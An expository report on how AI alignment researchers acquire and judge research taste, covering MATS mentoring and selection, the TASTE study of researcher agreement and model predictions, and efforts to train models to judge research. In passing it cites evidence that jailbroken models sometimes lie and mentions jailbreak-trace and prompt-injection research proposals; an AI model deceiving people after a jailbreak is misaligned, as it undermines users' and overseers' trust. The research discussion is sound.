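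Practice varies among the other mentors at MATS. A group that builds cybersecurity tests assigns the direction and lets fellows decide how to pursue it. A mentor who works on controlling untrusted AI proposes several projects but also allows fellows to suggest their own. Arthur Conmy values good judgment about next steps but finds it easier to steer a project himself than to teach someone from scratch to execute quickly. This is a sensible way to divide three months of work, but because the fellow inherits her problem at first, she gets the least practice in choosing one, which Olah considers central to research taste.

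MATS also tries to measure taste before training begins. In the summer 2026 round, some mentors gave applicants a test that asked them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 applicants with the mentors' decisions. In random pairs of one applicant whom at least one mentor ranked as a candidate and one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The main application score, based on research experience, technical ability and soft skills, did about as well (62%), yet the two scores were almost uncorrelated. So the test seems to measure something that mentors value and the application score doesn't capture, though nobody has shown that the test predicts good research.

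MATS flagged 24 of these applicants for misusing AI tools. They averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the 55 applicants in the top category, who averaged 64.4. Some may have been capable without the tools, but the tools could probably produce answers that scored well on a test of taste. Mentors ranked only three of the 24.

Mentors also differ in what they look for. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that interpretability mentors favored mathematical ability and relevant research skills, while control and oversight mentors favored software engineering and soft skills. A high score on the main application did not predict performance on a later task that Anthropic designed, but only 87 people took that task, and they had already passed a demanding selection.

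### What becomes of the fellows

MATS reports on its website that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In an earlier announcement, it reported that 80% of those who finished before 2025 worked in the field and 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. The 75% and 80% figures cover different groups and may define the field differently, so they do not necessarily show a decline. Participants rated MATS 9.4 out of 10. At Anthropic, over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows later joined the company full time.

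People who win one of 120 places from a field of 2,200 would often have done well without the program, as Professor Adler's students would have without her, so these impressive numbers may overstate its effect. A fairer test would compare fellows with the applicants whom mentors ranked just too low to get an offer. Even this would measure the program's effect on careers rather than on judgment. The good ratings show that fellows were satisfied but don't measure whether they now choose problems better.

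The programs may also reward fellows for the wrong kind of project. One MATS mentor thought most of the projects at a poster session were shallow. The mentor granted that nobody can do much deep work in three months, but also blamed the fellows' incentives, because a finished, easily understood result helps them more in the job market than three months of careful thought. For the next cohort, the mentor picked people who seemed happy to sit and think. In the same public discussion, a MATS staff member said that more and more mentors cared mainly about the ability to carry out research, and that many of them thought taste could be learned on the job.

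### Learning from so few people

If fellows can learn taste on the job, it matters whose taste they learn. MATS describes its selection process as a "chain of trust", in which it chooses advisors, who choose mentors, who choose fellows. This lets its staff support research outside their expertise. It could also spread a blind spot that the advisors share. If they underrate a problem, they may pass over the mentors who work on it, and then no mentor will propose it to fellows. Fellows who later become mentors may repeat the pattern.

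A young field also has no settled record of whose taste was right. Nanda used to be very excited about completely reverse-engineering neural networks into something people could understand. He now thinks this is basically doomed, because models seem to combine some understandable structure with a very long tail of obscure rules of thumb. He prefers simpler methods with a practical use, such as detectors that take little compute and flag requests for help with a biological weapon. Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, and any trainee who learned to predict his earlier ratings would have learned to overrate a whole research program by his present standards. His present standards could be wrong too. And if leading researchers disagree about the same proposals, a trainee's taste will depend partly on which of them takes her on.

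In a reply that Olah collected, the cryptographer Sergey Gorbunov advised junior researchers not to listen to their mentors at all, because graduate school is the only time they can fail as often as they need to. He noted that readers could use this advice as a reason to ignore it. Olah suspects that many doctoral students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start, though others would thrive.

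Newcomers who work alone often repeat mistakes that an experienced researcher could have warned them about. Kwa started his journal partly because he thought scientists were probably repeating one another's errors. Nanda says newcomers to interpretability often redo published work or become too attached to flawed ideas. Chan once spent a month on a tree-shaped neural network for language, mostly fixing the code, because he felt it was his only idea. The design turned out to be the wrong way to model language. These are anecdotes, and mentors mostly meet newcomers who want help, so they may underestimate how many manage without it.

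Another of Chan's failures is harder to blame on isolation. He spent several months at an AI research center in Berkeley on a project that relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are supposed to estimate their own uncertainty. Many of his colleagues were also enthusiastic about them after a series of papers by impressive professors. A few months after the project failed, an engineer at the center found that many of these methods, including the one Chan had used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions. Chan thinks he would have saved a lot of effort if he had trusted the papers less and tried such problems first.

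A trainee can protect herself from a mentor's mistake this way if the question has a quick test. But *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest, especially where researchers can use experiments or formal methods. She can't use a toy problem to check whether she has chosen the right failure to worry about. She could ask a second mentor, and some MATS projects have one. But these co-mentors asked to join the project, so they are unlikely to be the ones who would have told her to drop it.

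## How far alignment researchers agree, and how well models predict their judgments

Two experienced alignment researchers may give a trainee opposite advice about the same project. In the TASTE study (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), published in August 2026, Baig and colleagues measured how often this happens by asking ten researchers to judge the same research proposals separately. They then tested whether AI models could predict the researchers' preferences.

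### How the study collected judgments

An AI model wrote all the proposals. Baig and colleagues started from 93 projects that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work backward from each one to a question that might have prompted it. One question was what research would help a company whose defenses against prompt injection keep scoring well in tests but let new kinds of attack through in real use. In prompt injection, an attacker hides malicious instructions in text that a model reads. The team settled on 45 questions, had the model generate 80 short proposals for each, and kept three per question, or 135 in all, favoring those that resembled the human proposals.

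A proposal that the team generated with a different setup illustrates the style. It concerns the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, which does not always reflect how it reached the answer. Breaking a question into smaller ones is among the few known ways to make this reasoning more faithful without retraining the model. The proposal was to sort other possible format changes into categories, such as asking the model to check its work or cite its sources. The researchers would then test the changes on a couple of models and see whether the successful changes worked together.

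In December 2025 the team entered this proposal and one other in the selection of projects for Anthropic's fellows without saying that a model had written them, and nobody noticed. The other proposal came 37th out of 74, and this one came last. The project looks sensible, and a newcomer might struggle to explain its low ranking. The reason may be that it invents categories, which the team's later instructions to the model describe as the most damaging habit in model-written proposals.

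The ten judges came from MATS and from Constellation, an AI safety research center, and had between six months and four years of experience. Four of them rated each set of three proposals. They had 90 minutes for five sets, or six minutes per proposal. They scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher), and rated their confidence in each set as weak, medium or strong.

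The four judges then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed the five sets for an hour, and afterwards each judge revised their own scores. Baig and colleagues could compare one judge's preferences with those of the two judges in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

### How often the researchers agreed

Before the discussions, researchers preferred the same proposal as someone in the other pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, the overall figure was 49%, but it was 68% for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Those judgments made up only about a fifth of the comparisons, some 60 in all, and the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from about 56% to 80%.

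Talking seems to have done more than cancel out random errors. Averaging a confident researcher's first score with the partner's should have canceled those errors just as well, but it produced less agreement (57%) than talking did.

To build a test for models, Baig and colleagues kept only clear-cut pairs of proposals, where one researcher scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both after discussion. The two proposals could answer different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but a few proposals recurred often, so the team capped each at ten appearances, leaving 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

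On these pairs, the estimated agreement with researchers from the other discussion was 77%. Often nobody in the other group had scored both proposals, so the team drew a score for each from whoever had rated it. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement. The 77% estimate also depends on which pairs they dropped, and random choices at the last step gave estimates from 70% to 82%.

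The 77% agreement rate between two alignment researchers therefore applies only when one of them has talked the proposals over, feels sure and sees a large difference between them. One person also supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

### Why they disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and used a model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
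| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More time and clearer writing could remove most of the misreadings, confusion and gaps in knowledge. Together with unclear questions, these account for 37% of the disagreements. Differences in expectations are harder to remove. An experiment could settle some of them, such as whether a technique generalizes, but others were about how future AI systems will behave.

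No experiment can settle how much novelty should count. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal to check directly whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another idea, citing evidence that jailbroken models sometimes lie. They understood each other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking.

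These results count against the idea that alignment mentors share one taste and hand it down. If two experienced people who read the same page agree about as often as they would by chance, their trainees will learn to prefer different projects. But the study probably understates how much researchers share. The proposals were similar in quality, with 72% of scores a 2 or a 3, and the judges sometimes rated work outside their specialty. A mentor usually knows far more about a trainee's project than anyone can learn in six minutes. Some of the judges were also closer to trainees than mentors, so a panel of senior researchers might agree more, or might hold firmer views and agree less.

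The high agreement on clear-cut pairs fits Wick's idea of a basic, shared layer of taste. Most real choices are probably less clear-cut, and in those a mentor's preference depends partly on a forecast about AI and partly on priorities. A trainee who hears only the verdict cannot tell the two apart. If one mentor rates her idea 4 and another rates it 2, she can ask both what they expect the experiment to find. If they expect the same result, they probably disagree about how much that result matters.

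### How well the models predicted the judgments

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the 92 pairs of proposals and the scoring instructions the researchers had used. Each model estimated the probability that a particular researcher had preferred the first proposal. The team averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals and versions with and without the original questions.

The scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Anthropic's Fable 5. General ability predicted the ranking poorly. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on other tests but scored 51% and 48%, while the smaller and older Haiku 4.5 scored 56%. Haiku's score depended heavily on the four proposals that appeared most often, and fell to 40% without them.

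More reasoning helped Fable 5, which rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. When it scored proposals one at a time, it rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats.

The order of the proposals affected many models' answers. Swapping them changed the stated probability by an average of 25 percentage points for the most affected model and about 4 points for Fable 5. Some of this was random variation between runs. Models whose answers changed more tended to score lower.

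The models also gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question. Judges were instructed to assume that every proposal did this well enough and to concentrate on the idea. But when both proposals addressed the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications were mainly about which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points on same-question pairs, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

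The team also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. The models' novelty ratings predicted the researchers' preferences fairly well, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51, but had little to do with the models' own preferences. The models tended to prefer the proposals they rated more important, and their importance ratings barely predicted the researchers' choices. So the models could often identify the newer idea but gave novelty less weight than these researchers did.

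### What a score of 60% can show

With 92 pairs, luck matters a great deal. If a model has a probability p of matching each label and the pairs are independent, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/92)

which is about 0.05, or 5 percentage points, for p near one half. The 95% interval around Fable 5's score therefore runs from about 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

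A model that guessed would reach 60% about one time in 25, but if 19 models guessed independently, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one would reach it. The 19 scores look much like guessing. They average 52% with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, while guessing would give an average of 50% and a standard deviation of about 5.2.

Fable 5 may still be doing better than chance, since its accuracy improved with effort and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs that came from different questions when it could see those questions. The 69% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is the highest of many figures the team calculated. The test gives fairly good evidence that Fable 5 predicted the labels less accurately than other researchers did, as the gap of 17 points is about two and a half times its standard error. The test cannot rank the leading models, because Fable 5, Kimi K3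 and Grok 4.5 scored within two points of one another.

The comparison also favors the researchers because they had discussed the proposals with a partner, while each model answered alone. Before the discussions, confident researchers who saw a two-point difference between proposals from different questions agreed with the other group only 59% of the time. A model that scores 60% may not be much worse than a researcher who has not discussed the proposals.

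The newest models in the study came out in July 2026. Later models may do better, as newer models have on tests that score experiments by their results.

### Why examples taught the models so little

An apprentice sees a mentor judge many cases. Baig and colleagues tried something similar by giving the models the researchers' scores, rankings and comments on 30 of the 45 questions, then testing the models on pairs from the other 15. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of five models predicted correctly.

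| Model | No guidance | Written instructions | Instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 59 |
| Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 41 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 66 |

The written instructions raised all five scores, some only very slightly. Adding examples helped two models but left the others the same or worse.

The models' justifications suggest why. One model, predicting which of two proposals a researcher known as R1 would prefer, chose the one based on documented real incidents over one that trained a classifier on model-written data. Its stated reasons were that R1 usually gave 3s, marked down projects that relied on synthetic data, and had given a rare 4 to a study of security flaws in code written by AI. The justification compared the proposals' features with those of projects R1 had already scored, and included almost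 nothing about whether either experiment would teach anyone something useful.

Human trainees can make the same mistake. A student who notices that her advisor likes real data can predict many of his ratings without understanding what he thinks real data is good for. But she will eventually propose a pointless study of real data, and he will tell her why it is pointless. The models had only a fixed record, which included comments but no feedback on their own attempts.

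Training a model on a larger set of examples may work better than putting examples in the prompt. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had written based on the scientists' own papers. Leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A much smaller model trained on those ratings did better and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. The scientists worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, so the result may not carry over to alignment.

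### Judging arguments instead of projects

Some alignment research consists mainly of argument, for example about how a future AI might reason when it meets a copy of itself. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure judgment about such questions. Philosophers still disagree about free will, but people on both sides often agree that a particular objection is strong, so Cooper and colleagues asked people to rate objections instead of conclusions. The first version of the dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Raters scored how central each critique was to the text, how strong, correct and clear it was, and how good it was overall.

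Three raters scored critiques of an argument meant to derive a moral obligation from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise is only about what she believes. The raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique was that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs as well. The raters gave that critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

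To check how far people agreed, four raters scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. They were told to change a score only for a reason, not because others disagreed. The raters' first scores were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average, on a combined measure where 0 is a perfect match, and their final scores were 0.06 to 0.07 away. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.17 away. Only three large disagreements remained among the raters. They closely agreed on one critique's strength although they held opposite views about its conclusion.

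These raters agreed much more than the TASTE researchers, perhaps because an argument can be judged from its text, while a project's value depends on results that don't exist yet. They also spent about nine minutes discussing each critique, compared with four minutes per proposal in TASTE. But most of them had designed the rating scheme together, and a group with less in common might have agreed less.

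Cooper and colleagues found that letting models reason at length before answering made little difference and sometimes made their rankings slightly worse. They suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill does not carry over. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and Fable 5's later improvement on TASTE suggests that this may be changing.

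*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) presents an index that combines an expanded version of the dataset with two other tests. The index is a project of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, with Anthropic. The dataset now has 1,461 arguments and counts for 60% of the index. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's score on the dataset is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts are inconsistent, even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

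Another 20% comes from logical consistency. For example, a model contradicts itself if it considers "A and B" more likely than A alone. The last 20% comes from 407 questions in decision theory that have correct answers. The highest score anyone could expect on the whole index is therefore about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6, with a margin of about 2 points. The best scores have risen steadily since late 2024. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to reach the limit on rated arguments about a year later.

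Yet Opus 5 was close to chance on TASTE. Luck could explain part of the contrast. The tasks also differ. A model can find the flaw in an argument by reasoning about the text, but to judge a proposal it has to guess what an experiment will show and how much the answer will matter. Differences in style may also make the arguments easier to tell apart. In the first version of the dataset, critiques by models were disproportionately weak, and long ones by the researchers were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues warned that a model could score well just by recognizing these differences.

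### Agreement and correctness

The main objection to TASTE is that a model can match its ten researchers and still be wrong, because they belong to the same small community and may share its mistakes. Nanda's change of mind about reverse-engineering neural networks shows how much a leading researcher's judgment can shift. If researchers had compiled such a test when that program was most popular, a model could have scored lower for correctly doubting it.

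Baig and colleagues answer that human judgment is the only standard available for the tasks that are hardest to verify, so they looked for cases where people agree. They also argue on practical grounds that a model that predicted experienced researchers' judgments well could replace some of their feedback and speed up research, even if it were no wiser than they are.

The practical argument is sound as far as it goes. A trainee who cannot get an hour with a mentor would benefit from a good prediction of what the mentor would say. But agreement is evidence of correctness only if the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

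q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

which gives q ≈ 0.87. A perfect judge would then match 87% of the labels, and a score near 50% would be a clear sign of poor judgment. If the researchers share a mistaken belief about how AI will develop, they could agree just as often and be right much less. The perfect judge would then score lower too, and a low score could mean either bad taste or better taste than theirs.

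Consistency tests avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on whose taste is correct. If a model changes its preference when two proposals switch order, at least one of its answers must be wrong. Passing such a test doesn't establish good taste, though, because a model can consistently prefer the worse proposal.

Other tests use measurable results or published research instead of a panel's opinion. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), the newer Opus 5.5 beat human experts at designing experiments for a fixed problem with a measurable result. This advantage may not extend to choosing the problem. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' proposals with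 what researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Because publications record what researchers chose to do, this test also rewards models for following fashion.

The most direct check would be to carry out both projects in some of the TASTE pairs. With two of Anthropic's fellows on each project, ten pairs would occupy 40 people for four months and cost up to $1.2 million in computing alone. Someone would then have to judge which result in each pair mattered more.

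## Training models to judge research

When Baig and colleagues gave models a few dozen scored sets of proposals to read, the models learned little about the judgment behind the scores. Training changes the model itself and can use far more examples, but it requires a way to mark each of the model's answers as right or wrong. A mentor who rates twenty ideas in an afternoon cannot rate hundreds of thousands. Researchers have therefore turned to signals that already exist in large quantities: citations, experimental results, checklists extracted from papers, and the histories of software projects.

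### Citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. They formed 720,341 pairs of papers, 83% of them in physics, from 2.1 million preprints published through 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same narrow subject and about the same date, but one had at least 8 more citations, and the gap was at least 30% of the larger count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, since the gap is 40% of 20, but papers with 100 and 80 would not, since the gap is only 20% of 100.

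They then trained language models to read the two titles, abstracts and dates, reason in writing, and name the more cited paper. During training, the model writes eight answers for each pair. A right answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training makes each answer more or less likely in future according to

A = (r − m)/s

where m is the average of the eight rewards and s is their standard deviation. If five of the eight answers are right, m is 0.625 and s is about 0.48, so each right answer gets about +0.8 and each wrong one about −1.3. Nobody tells the model which arguments were good. It just comes to favor the kinds of reasoning that tend to end in the right choice.

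One pair consisted of two papers published a week apart in July 2025. The first introduced Group Sequence Policy Optimization, an algorithm for training language models. The second introduced Self-Foveate, a way of generating more varied and difficult instructions to train them on. The judge listed the papers' dates, topics and practical relevance, the dynamics of the field, and citation momentum as factors. It chose the algorithm, and its stated reason was that optimization methods last longer than techniques for making training data, which change often. The choice was correct, and a mentor might have said the same. But she would probably also have asked whether the experiments supported the claims, which the judge did not list as a factor.

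The table shows how training changed the accuracy of the larger of two recent judges, which has 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Pairs | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
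| Online attention | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

A model got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly in both orders, so one that guessed at random each time would score 25%. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 81.6% on the first test, so the training brought a fairly small model up to the level of a strong general one. The test pairs were easier than many real choices. On the first test, the papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half the larger count. For the test of peer review, Tong and colleagues took papers from the top and bottom tenths of each year's scores, and the typical gap was about six points on a ten-point scale.

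To test transfer between fields, they trained another judge only on computer science. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics, so some of what makes a paper widely cited seems to be shared across fields. The evidence for biology is much weaker, because the gain there was only nine pairs.

Tong and colleagues also trained a second model to propose follow-ups to existing papers. It writes eight ideas for each paper, a smaller judge model compares them in pairs, and each idea's reward is the fraction of the others it beats. After training, a panel of three other language models preferred the model's ideas to those of its untrained version for 81.5% of papers. When an untrained judge supplied the rewards, the figure was still 73.0%, so much of the improvement did not depend on citation data. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the panel judged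 only abstracts and that nobody carried out the ideas. The model learned to write abstracts that other models predicted would be cited, but these may not describe better research.

### Whether the judge has learned fashion

The main objection to citations is that they reward visibility and fashion. Tong and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest versions of this by testing the judge on 541 pairs of papers that shared an author, a subject and a three-month period, and on 245 pairs whose titles and abstracts were closely similar in meaning. On both tests, training raised the accuracy of the two recent judges by 8 to 12 points. The judges had therefore learned more than which broad topics are popular or which authors are famous. Tong and colleagues still call citations an imperfect signal, since some important papers are ignored for years, and say such systems should assist human judgment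 rather than replace it.

The other tests by Tong and colleagues do less to answer the objection. One measures online attention by counting mentions in places such as social media and the news, which they say does not measure scientific quality. They treat the judge's success on it as evidence that its judgment generalizes, but a judge that had learned what gets noticed would also succeed. Likewise, knowing what was fashionable in 2024 would still help a judge predict citations to papers from 2025. A more telling test would use papers that other scientists ignored for a decade and then came to rely on. Szegedy said most of his best work had at first looked useless to everybody, and a judge trained on early citations would learn to reject such work.

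Timing is also a problem, because an abstract usually reports the results. Predicting how other scientists will receive a finished paper is closer to a journal editor's skill.

*TastyBench* comes closer to the mentor's problem. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes the benchmark, which ranks 38 papers from early 2024 by citation velocity, the rate at which they gained citations. All the papers are about improving language models' reasoning by reinforcement learning. Models compared short summaries of the papers' core ideas, and GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the others tested were all about equally bad at predicting the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with a correlation of 0.525, when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results.

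These models did poorly partly because the papers were all on one narrow topic and had at least 20 citations each. A trainee's options are usually this similar, so high accuracy on pairs with large citation gaps may not show how well a model could advise her. However, the developers had no human scores for comparison, and they suspect that citation velocity is a flawed measure of taste. They also distinguish strategic taste, which is choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Citations provide some evidence of strategic taste, but experimental results are a better guide to tactical taste.

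### Experimental results

It is easy to misjudge a research idea before anyone has tried it. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out, written either by an expert or by a language model. Reviewers had scored the ideas beforehand, and earlier work had found that reviewers considered the model's ideas more novel. After the projects were finished, the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the experts' ideas now scored higher on many measures. The model that wrote those ideas is long out of date, but training could still run into the same problem. If the reward comes from reviewers' first impressions, a model may learn to write proposals that impress reviewers whether or not the ideas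 work.

Model judges have the same weakness. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, October 2026) took 26 ideas and compared the versions that researchers had carried out, with the results removed, to untested rewrites that a model had produced in one attempt. A judging model rated the researchers' versions more novel, by 19 pairs to 3, but it rated the rewrites more feasible, by 16 to 8, and was close to even overall. The judge was not necessarily wrong, because an untested idea can be better than a tested one, but the comparison shows that it could not reliably recognize the work of people who had learned something from experiments.

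Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used experimental results as the training signal. They collected pairs of methods that the same paper had compared, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and removed the results from the descriptions. The model had to predict which method had done better on more benchmarks. Without this training, GPT-4.1 did about as well as guessing. After training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a search tool for earlier papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

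A system could take a shortcut by picking the newer method, because papers usually report that their own method won. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was similar when the older method had won. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea did not mislead the system either.

Twenty-five researchers also judged 45 pairs in language processing, with five people voting on each pair. The researchers' votes were right on 22 pairs and the system was right on 29. The seven-pair difference could be luck. But the specialists' combined votes did no better than chance, which is striking because trainees rely on their mentors for this kind of forecast. A mentor usually has more information than these researchers, who spent about nine minutes on each pair and had no experience of the project.

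*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, May 2026) reported that a trained model with only 8 billion parameters correctly judged 77.1% of pairs from public leaderboards, against 61.1% for GPT-5. The two ideas in a pair can come from different papers. Wen and colleagues avoided such pairs because one group may simply have tuned its method more carefully. The main test also used ideas from the same years as the training data, so it required less foresight.

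Both teams found that models learned verdicts more easily than verdicts with reasons. Mule and colleagues' model's score fell to 71.35% when they trained it to explain its choice first. Wen and colleagues' model scored 77% when trained on verdicts alone, but only 48% when trained on explanations it had written itself. They suspect these explanations were poor because the untrained model hardly understood the task. The successful models resemble Polanyi's experts, who can recognize more than they can explain. This seriously limits their use to a trainee, who needs the reason to make the next decision herself.

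The most recent results are about choosing the next experiment. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (October 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues collected records of 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models, which had used about 172,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. They gave a model records of earlier experiments and had it predict how much each new change would help. They scored how well the predicted order of the changes matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With records from the same project, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, records from other, similar projects raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

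Wang and colleagues put the records in the prompt instead of training on them, though they see such data as material for future training. In one project, the weakest of 13 models did better with the records than the strongest did without them. Longer reasoning raised one model's score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while the records raised it to 0.89. The examples in TASTE had helped much less, perhaps because hundreds of measured results are more informative than a few dozen sets of opinions about projects nobody has carried out.

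Experience from one project can still mislead in another. In one case, a simple statistical method used similar past changes to predict the effect of a variant of Muon, an algorithm that adjusts a model during training. Most of those had helped, so it predicted an improvement. But the new project already used Muon, and the change made the results worse. A language model given no records of past changes predicted the loss almost exactly. A trainee who had only memorized that Muon variants usually help would have made the same mistake as the statistical method.

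Researchers also have to decide when to stop a training run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) used 682 public runs to test whether models could forecast the rest of a run from its first fifth. The strongest models matched the best curve-fitting method on smooth curves and beat it on noisy ones. Records of related runs reduced the error on smooth curves by 39%. But no method reliably predicted which runs would fail, and all of them lost most of their forecasting skill when the log was sparse.

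All these tests depend on the measured result meaning what the researchers think it means. A model trained to predict numbers like those from Kwa's early runs on the Go program might have recommended more experiments of the same kind, whereas the hypothetical mentor questioned the measurement.

### Checklists taken from papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, took inspiration from apprenticeship, where an advisor sets a goal and criticizes the student's plan before the student runs anything. They used a language model to extract a research goal from each of a set of papers, along with a rubric of ten things a good plan for that goal should contain. A second model learned to write plans for the goal without seeing the rubric. A frozen copy of that second model, which could see the rubric, graded the plans.

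One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. The rubric required the method to be fully automatic and work for many tools, as the goal had stated. It also required a way to explore varied uses of each tool, which the goal had not mentioned. For each rubric item, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as whether it was specific and free of overlooked flaws. An item counted only if that part violated none of the guidelines, so a plan that satisfied seven of ten items scored 0.7. Goel and colleagues limited the plans' length because longer plans tend to cover more items.

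In a study that took 225 hours of experts' time, machine learning researchers preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the rubric items. The 2026 conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that they preferred the trained model's plans to Grok-4-Thinking's for 59.6% of goals. These judgments came from people outside the training loop, so they are stronger evidence than a panel of models' judgments would be. But the experts read the plans without carrying them out, so they could have been misled, as the reviewers in Si's study were.

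A rubric item resembles a mentor's comment more than a citation count does, because it identifies what is missing. But it also relies on hindsight. Another item in the documentation example required learning by trial and error, the way people learn to use tools. That seems to have been the paper's own solution, and a plan with a different one would lose a point. Goel and colleagues reply that the grades can be imperfect as long as they push the model in the right direction on average. They leave judgments of novelty and value to the human researchers who set the goals, so their method teaches a model how to plan research but not how to choose a problem.

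### Records of the work itself

Papers leave out most of the decisions that a mentor sees. Li and Chen reconstructed several projects with help from the researchers or from the researchers' own writing. In one, the researchers wanted to train a system to turn tables into sentences using only a few hundred examples. Their first system copied the values correctly but wrote ungrammatical text. They concluded that copying was easy to learn from so few examples but grammar was not. They then reread a paper and saw that its method had separable parts for copying values and producing language. They kept the copying part and replaced the other with a pretrained model.

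Someone who knew only the first system's score might also have thought of using a pretrained model, but would not have known why to keep the copying half. Li and Chen argue that researchers should record such reasons as they go, because a code history can later confirm only the order of events. They propose training models on these records but have not yet done so.

*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses code histories as training data. Many researchers save successive versions of their code in a public repository. Gong and colleagues used a language model to read the changes between versions and group them into research decisions. For example, changes to a component, a training script and a graph might together mean "try a new component in place of the old one". From about 15,000 papers at a major machine learning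 conference, they found 599 projects with usable histories and extracted 13,271 decisions. The projects' researchers later abandoned 11.5% of these decisions and replaced another 12.1%, so a reader of the final papers might never learn about roughly 3,100 of them.

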